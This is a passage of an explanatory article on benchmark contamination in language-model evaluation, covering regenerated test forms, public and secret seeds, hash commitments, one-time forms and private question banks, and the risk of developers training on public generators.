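| New names only | 85.8% |
| New numbers only | 82.3% |
| New names and numbers | 79.3% |

Changing only the names didn't lower the score, but this isn't evidence against contamination, because a memorized answer stays correct when the numbers don't change. The lower score with new numbers fits both contamination and harder arithmetic. The further 3-point drop when the names changed too is more informative. If both kinds of form used the same number ranges, bigger numbers can't explain the drop, and with 50 forms of each kind it is too large to be chance. Familiar names may have helped the models recall how to solve the problem, or some of the new combinations of names and numbers may have confused them for reasons unrelated to memorization.

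The drop itself gives the least support to the claim that the models couldn't reason. Either arithmetic errors or memorization could cause a drop in a model that reasons fairly well, and Phi-2's results with Python suggest that calculation is a large part of its problem.

Better evidence comes from a separate test, GSM-NoOp, which adds an irrelevant detail to each question. In one example, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of the last day's kiwis are smaller than average. Both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted those five from the total. GPT-4o scored 94.9% on the ordinary new questions but 63.1% on GSM-NoOp, and o1-preview fell from 92.7% to 77.4%. Ivanova and colleagues found that every model did significantly worse on GSM-NoOp than on GSM8K, and they considered this the most interesting result for the debate about reasoning. But the test measures how much irrelevant facts distract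 models, so it doesn't show whether any model had memorized GSM8K.

A cleaner experiment would replace each number in the original questions with a new one that has the same number of digits. If scores still fell, bigger numbers would no longer be a plausible cause.

### Newer models

The re-analysis by Długosz and colleagues covers only open models from the original study, with 2 to 27 billion parameters. It leaves out the four OpenAI models, so its findings may not apply to larger or more recent models.

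Results on later models vary. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2026) reports that versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B all scored lower on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K. In *Adaptive Coopetition* (2025), GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored about 92% and 91% on 5,000 GSM-Symbolic questions and scored similarly on GSM8K.

*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) compares three models, including Qwen-2.5-7B and Qwen-2.5-32B, on 800 questions from each benchmark. When the models wrote out their steps, they scored 1.4 points lower on GSM-Symbolic on average, which could easily be chance. When they had to answer immediately, they scored 4.3 points lower. Both main explanations predict this pattern, since a model that can't write out its work depends more on memory and also has more trouble with big numbers.

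For the strongest models, these questions are probably too easy to show whether a lower score would come from harder questions or from memorization of the originals. GPT-4o scored about 95% on both the originals and the new versions in the 2024 study, which leaves little room for a measurable drop. The versions with added clauses are harder, but they have no counterparts in GSM8K, so we have no original score to compare them with.

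## Reproducible tests that stay unseen

The templates and questions in GSM-Symbolic are public, so researchers could re-examine the benchmark, but any developer can also train a model on that material. Other people need to be able to check a regenerated benchmark without exposing its questions to models beforehand. How much these aims conflict depends on what other people need to repeat.

### What it means to reproduce a result

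A second team could rebuild the same form, draw a new one, or test the same conclusion with its own methods:

| What the team repeats | What it needs | Why results can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| The same form | Code, settings and seeds | The model's answers vary between attempts |
| A new form from the same generator | Code and settings | The instances change, and sometimes the templates |
| The conclusion | A clear statement of the claim | Questions, prompts, models or statistics differ |

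An evaluator can keep the seeds secret and still let others draw comparable test forms, because they need the seeds only to rebuild the same form. Making a form public also doesn't guarantee a sound conclusion. The GSM-Symbolic questions were public, but the large drop published for Gemma-7b disappeared when Długosz and colleagues reran the model.

Unfixed seeds can also change a conclusion. ProcGen is a set of video games with generated levels, which researchers use to test game-playing agents. By default, it picks the evaluation levels with an unseeded random draw. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (2026) compares two agent designs on three draws. The trained agents stayed the same, but the p-value for one difference ranged from 0.028 to 0.27, so a researcher with a single draw could have found that difference significant or not, depending on the draw.

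### From a lower score to contamination

Suppose a model scores lower on fresh questions than on old ones. Concluding that it had memorized the old ones takes three further premises:

1. Both forms are equally hard for a model that has seen neither.
2. The drop is larger than the normal variation between forms.
3. The evaluator tested the model in the same way both times.

If all three hold, the model had an advantage on the old questions that it did not have on the new ones, most likely because it had been exposed to the old questions.

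With the same testing procedure, the observed drop has three parts:

$$\text{drop} = c + d + e.$$

Here $c$ is the effect of contamination, $d$ is the difference in difficulty and $e$ is chance. If an equivalence test has shown that $d$ is at most $m$ points, and the drop has a standard error of $s$, then a cautious lower limit for the effect of contamination is

$$c \ge \text{drop} - m - 1.96\,s.$$

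For the model that fell from 78% to 74%, we assume the forms differ in difficulty by at most 1 point. With 400 items per form, $s$ is 2.5 points and the limit is about −2, so the drop is not evidence of contamination. With 10,000 items per form, $s$ is 0.5 points, and contamination accounts for at least 2 of the 4 points.

A skeptical reader needs to be able to check $m$ and $s$ by drawing more forms and scoring models that finished training before the old form came out. If the generator is secret, the reader has to trust that the forms are equally difficult.

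An evaluator can defend a claim of equal difficulty much more easily by drawing two random sets of seeds for the same generator, publishing one and keeping the other private. Any difference in difficulty between the sets is due to chance, and using more seeds shrinks it. GSM-Symbolic couldn't include this comparison because its original questions didn't come from a generator.

### What to record

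To rebuild a form and score it in the same way, another team needs all of the following:

| Record | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| Code version, including software libraries | The same seed produces different questions after an update |
| Seeds | Nobody can rebuild the form |
| Difficulty settings | A new form has a different mix of easy and hard questions |
| Grader, including the version of any model that judges answers | The same answers get different marks |
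| Prompts, and limits on steps or tools | The model has more or less help than before |
| Exact model version | The provider has updated the model under the same name |

Zhang and colleagues link each result on LLMEval-Fair, the exam-question benchmark described earlier, to a dated release of the model, such as the November 2024 version of GPT-4o.

Freezing the code before drawing the seed also prevents anyone from adjusting it until a particular draw gives the desired result. *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn* (2026), a preregistered study of how models generalize, froze 38 files of code and analysis rules and archived them publicly. It then drew its master seed and excluded every seed used during development.

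Few evaluations report this much. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, had two outside coders examine 41 evaluation papers and documents from AI organizations. Only 13% of the documents reported how much effort went into getting good answers from the model, such as the number of attempts. The coders often disagreed about how to classify a document, so the exact percentage is uncertain. The researchers propose attaching a short form to each score, with fields for contamination controls and regeneration that can be answered "unknown".

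### A deliberate leak

A particle physicist released *PARAMETR-Bench* in 2026 as a proof of concept. It combines seeded tasks with a deliberate attempt to get some of them into future training data.

Its four main tasks give an AI agent images, tables and text files to analyze without network access. In one, the agent estimates how fast the universe is expanding from simulated observations of galaxies and stars. The generator draws the true value from a distribution centered away from real measurements, so recalling the textbook value doesn't help. In the other three, the agent calibrates the brightness of pulsating stars, finds the mass of an invented particle, and reads the frequency of a power supply from a plotted curve.

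An analysis with many steps needs detailed grading criteria that match the new data. The developer writes each criterion as a template, for example that the agent found the right redshift for a particular galaxy to within some tolerance. The generator fills in the galaxy, the redshift and the tolerance from the same values it used to create the data. This keeps the criteria and the data consistent, though any bug in the generator affects both. A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then marks each criterion as passed or failed.

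In May 2026 the developer tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 Mini and DeepSeek V4 Pro on two sets of four seeds, all at the hard level. Each set has 16 task instances and about 1,900 criteria. The developer then published one set, seeds 10 to 13, with all the input files, prompts and correct answers, and kept the other set private.

The plan is to score later models on both sets, beginning about a year after publication. If a model's training data included the published files, it should do better on the public seeds than on the private ones. The 2026 results provide a baseline. Those models had seen neither set before the test, so any gap between their scores on the two sets reflects difficulty or chance.

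Two models scored lowest on the hard level, as intended, but scored lower on easy tasks than on medium ones. With only two seeds, this could be chance. The developer also suggests that what is hard for people may not be hard for models, and that higher levels use larger datasets, so each mistake lowers the score less. The leak test doesn't depend on the order of the levels, since both of its sets are at the hard level. But an evaluator couldn't rely on these labels to hold a difficulty mix constant.

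### How large a leak would show

The 1,900 criteria are far from independent, because an agent that gets an early step wrong usually fails the later criteria as well. The design effect shows how much this matters. With about 119 criteria per instance and a model that passes 60% of them, the smallest gap that the comparison would detect 80% of the time is:

| Correlation between criteria in one instance | Design effect | Standard error of the gap | Detectable gap |
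|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.6 points | 4.5 points |
| 0.1 | 12.8 | 5.7 points | 16 points |
| 0.3 | 36.3 | 9.6 points | 27 points |

The true correlation is unknown, but zero is implausible. In a pilot run with a single seed, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 74% with a limit of 10 steps and 65% with a limit of 15. Extra steps shouldn't make an agent worse, so much of that difference was probably noise.

Subtracting the gap found in the 2026 models would remove some of the noise, since an instance that is hard for one model is often hard for others. More private seeds would also help, and would require only more model runs. But the public set has only four seeds, so at a correlation of 0.1, the smallest detectable gap would be about 11 points even with unlimited private seeds. Detecting a 5-point gap would take about 40 seeds in each set, so it would be worth publishing many more seeds now.

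A leak may well have a smaller effect than that. A little-known dataset may appear only a few times in a web crawl, and so few copies barely mattered in Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* also reports that further training on fresh data weakens the effect, and that long solutions are exponentially harder to memorize than short ones. But the answers in *PARAMETR-Bench* are mostly single numbers, which are easier to memorize.

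With so few seeds, the absence of a gap would not be enough to conclude that the benchmark resists contamination even after direct exposure, though the developer would treat it as evidence of this. The files might never have entered the training data, or they might have raised the score by 8 points without anyone being able to tell.

### Public seeds and secret seeds

Publishing the seeds lets anyone rebuild the form and check the scores, but it also lets a developer train on the exact questions. Keeping the seeds secret prevents both the checking and the training.

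A public generator with secret seeds is a partial solution. In *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026), a test for AI agents in electrical engineering, the operator generates hidden questions from public cases with a private seed instead of storing them. Outsiders can read exactly how the program does this. The agents' answers also stay private, because a good answer would reveal the solution.

Public rules let people find faults without seeing the test. *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) presents ten generators of medical-physics calculations, such as the thickness of a shielding wall. Two separate implementations of the solvers agreed on 60,000 questions, but both followed the same written specification, which contained a mistake. After testing the models, Nusrat checked the specification against the official report on shielding and found two places where the questions misstated the report or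 left something unspecified. The four best models had given nine answers that were marked wrong, and four of those had followed the report.

Outsiders can't check how the evaluator chose the seed. In the running example, scores on 400-item forms vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. An evaluator who secretly tried 20 seeds and reported only the highest score would raise a model's reported score by an average of 3.4 points.

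A seed also has to be hard to guess. *TeamBench* (2026), which tests teams of AI agents, publishes seeds 0 to 2 and reserves seeds 5 and up for its hidden leaderboard. Anyone with the public generator could run seed 5. The leaderboard software avoids this by drawing new seeds from a private random state when someone submits a model.

### Committing to seeds in advance

An evaluator can prove that the seeds were fixed before the test without revealing them. The method uses a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, and finding a different file that gives it is impractical. The procedure is:

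1. Generate a long random key, and publish its hash together with the code version.
2. Derive the seeds from the key, build the form and score the models.
3. Publish the key, so that anyone can check it against the hash and rebuild the form.
4. Start again with a new key for the next form.

The key must be long. If it were a number below a million, anyone could hash every candidate in a few seconds and find it.

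Nusrat uses a 32-byte key, which is far too long to guess. The published hashes fix the grader and the parameters and wording of every test question. If the questions leak, a new key will produce a fresh set. Nusrat keeps the test questions private and scores other people's models on request, so outsiders can't verify the scores unless Nusrat reveals the key, after which that set of questions would no longer be unseen.

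A commitment alone doesn't stop an evaluator from trying 20 keys and committing to the best one. Public randomness can prevent this. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) uses a beacon, a network of computers that publishes a new random value every three seconds. The owner of a private dataset first commits to every item. A later beacon value then decides which items the owner must reveal, so the owner can't pick the best-looking ones.

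On a 400-item form with 20 faulty answer keys, revealing each item with 10% probability would expose at least one faulty item 88% of the time. It would also use up about 40 items.

An evaluator could apply the same idea to seeds by committing to a secret key and then combining it with a later beacon value. Nobody could have chosen the resulting test form, and rebuilding it would require the key.

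The remaining loophole is that an owner can make several commitments and show only the most favorable one. Karamuk and colleagues calculate that if 10 of 1,000 items are bad and a tenth of the items are revealed, the owner has a 35% chance of hiding all the bad ones. With five secret attempts, the chance rises to 88%. Their protocol therefore requires each audit to be named in advance and allows only one commitment per name.

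No commitment can show that the evaluator kept the key from a favored developer. Testing a model through its provider's servers also sends the provider every question, so a test form is safest the first time anyone uses it.

### One-time forms and private question banks

ArxivRoll uses each test form only once. In *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?*, Liang, Yu and colleagues build a new form every six months from recent scientific preprints. The model has to put shuffled sentences in order, fill in missing sentences or choose the next passage. After the evaluation, they publish the form and mark it as expired.

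To check stability, they generated the test 32 times from the same computer-science papers and scored Llama3-8B on each version. The standard deviation was between 0.7 and 1.0 points for all three kinds of task, about what chance would produce. But reusing the papers removes the variation between papers, just as reusing templates removes the variation between templates, so the experiment can't show whether a test generated from next year's papers will be equally hard.

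ArxivRoll's measure of cheating is much weaker than its method of releasing tests. For each subject, Liang and colleagues compare a model's accuracy on a public benchmark, $M_p$, with its accuracy on the new test, $M_c$:

$$\frac{2(M_p - M_c)}{M_p + M_c}.$$

A model that scores 90% on a public mathematics test and 30% on reordering sentences from mathematics papers gets a value of 1, even if it has never seen either test. The comparison does not meet the premise that the tests are equally difficult, because the tasks are completely different.

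Some of the low scores also look like formatting failures. On the computer-science reordering task, Qwen3-8B got 31.0%, but the larger Qwen3-14B got 4.7%, below the roughly 25% expected from guessing among four options. The models had only 50 tokens, or about 40 words, to answer, so some may have run out before choosing an option.

One-time forms are a good way to keep questions secret during testing and still let people check them later, but a model that comes out after a form is released needs a new one. Comparing that model with older ones then depends on how well the forms match, unless the evaluator reruns the older models on the new form.

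With a private question bank, testers don't have to write new questions for every test. Zhang and colleagues drew samples of 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 questions from LLMEval-Fair's bank, and the model ranking stayed the same. They also tested for leaks by asking six models to fill in missing parts of 1,000 questions. Most models completed fewer questions from the private bank than from two public Chinese-language test sets. But o3-mini completed more from the private bank, and Claude Sonnet 4 completed 179, the same number as from a public English test set. Models can fill some blanks from general knowledge, so these counts are hard to interpret.

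The bank also began as university exam questions, which may have circulated elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues have since released all 220,000 questions so that others can reproduce their work, but the bank can therefore no longer provide unseen questions for models trained after the release.

### Releasing questions that models can't train on

*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* argues that private benchmarks limit independent checks and that constantly changing ones make progress hard to track. It instead proposes publishing questions in a form that models can answer but not learn from.

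Under the proposal, the evaluator would publish the correct answer to each question and the numbers a model computes while processing it, but not the question's text. These numbers are the key–value cache, which stores intermediate results, and one further set of internal numbers. A model needs only these to begin its answer, whereas ordinary training needs the words. Each model has its own internal format, so other models would need the numbers translated into theirs.

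The paper offers no experiment to support this argument, which has several weaknesses. Researchers have recovered text from such caches for some types of model. Translation could introduce errors that lower a model's score, and outsiders couldn't read the questions to look for mistakes. The paper suggests comparing scores on the original and encoded versions of existing benchmarks.

The method would probably prevent accidental contamination, since a web crawl would collect no readable questions. It seems less likely to stop a determined developer, who could load the published cache and train the model to produce the published answer from it. And if the benchmark's generator is public, the rules that produce the questions are still visible.

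### Training on the generator

Fresh seeds guarantee new questions, but the most serious objection to regenerated benchmarks is that a developer can produce millions of similar ones with the same public program. In *BeyondBench*, Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues generate problems for 44 algorithmic tasks and say this keeps each test uncontaminated. The individual problems are uncontaminated, but a model could still have practiced on the same 44 generators.

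New instances can also overlap heavily with old ones. In *TeamBench*, files from new seeds had an average overlap of 0.71 with the development versions, where 1 means identical content. According to its documentation, new seeds reduce the memorization of exact values but do not remove broader contamination.

Generators suit training because they supply unlimited problems with automatic answers. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a project that further trains DeepSeek-V4 models, builds optimization problems from seeded generators and filters out duplicates. In *SymPyBench*, Imani, Moon and colleagues offer 90% of their 15,000 generated physics problems for training and keep 10% for testing. An official training set at least gives every developer the same opportunity to practice. But if instances of one template appear in both the training and test sets, the test measures little more than whether a model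 can handle new values.

Comparing scores on public and private seeds can't detect that a model has been trained on the generator, because the model will do equally well on both.

Whether such practice counts as contamination depends on what the score is meant to measure. Angulo and colleagues count earlier access to similar material as contamination when it lets a model earn the score without having the ability being measured. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) recommends a test based on Caesar ciphers, which shift every letter by a fixed number of places. A model that has practiced until it can decode any text with any shift has learned the whole skill, so it makes little sense to call that practice contamination. Ten generators cover a much smaller part of medical physics, so a model could master them without learning the rest of the subject.

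Nusrat's benchmark contains an example of each outcome. Claude Sonnet 5.5 left out a necessary correction for distance in 19 of 20 radiation-dose calculations. Practice on the generator could teach it to include the correction, which would be a real improvement. But the shielding generator uses a rule that, in two published examples, made the wall 1.3% thinner than it should be. A model that learned this rule would score higher on the benchmark but be worse at designing walls.

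Angulo and colleagues suggest deciding before the test which changes to the questions, such as new names, new numbers or irrelevant details, shouldn't affect the ability being tested. The evaluator then reports the scores on both versions, and a difference beyond chance is evidence that the model relied on familiar patterns. They also list regenerating the questions from a published generator as a remedy. New questions can expose a model that memorized an older benchmark's patterns, but not one that trained on the published generator.

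The better test is to measure how far the improvement extends beyond the generator. Suppose two developers start from the same model and train it on output from a public generator:

| Test | Before training | Model A afterwards | Model B afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| New seeds, public generator | 60% | 90% | 90% |
| Private generator for the same skill | 55% | 82% | 58% |
| Handwritten questions for the same skill | 50% | 75% | 52% |

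Model A has learned most of the skill, while Model B has mainly learned the generator's patterns. The three tests don't need to be equally hard, because the comparison uses each model's gain on each test.

There is some reason to expect results like Model B's, since Phi-3.5 gained little general skill from the template practice Mirzadeh and colleagues gave it. But Phi-3.5 is only one small model, and newer models and training methods may transfer skills better.

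An evaluator can run this check on a finished model without its scores from before training. The evaluator first tests models released before the public generator on both the public and private generators, to learn how the two scores normally relate. If a new model's public score is far higher than its private score would predict, the model was probably trained on the public generator's questions. A different team should write the private generator, since a second program by the same team might share the first one's wording and mistakes. The private generator's team can publish a hash of its code in advance, then release the code when a replacement is ready.
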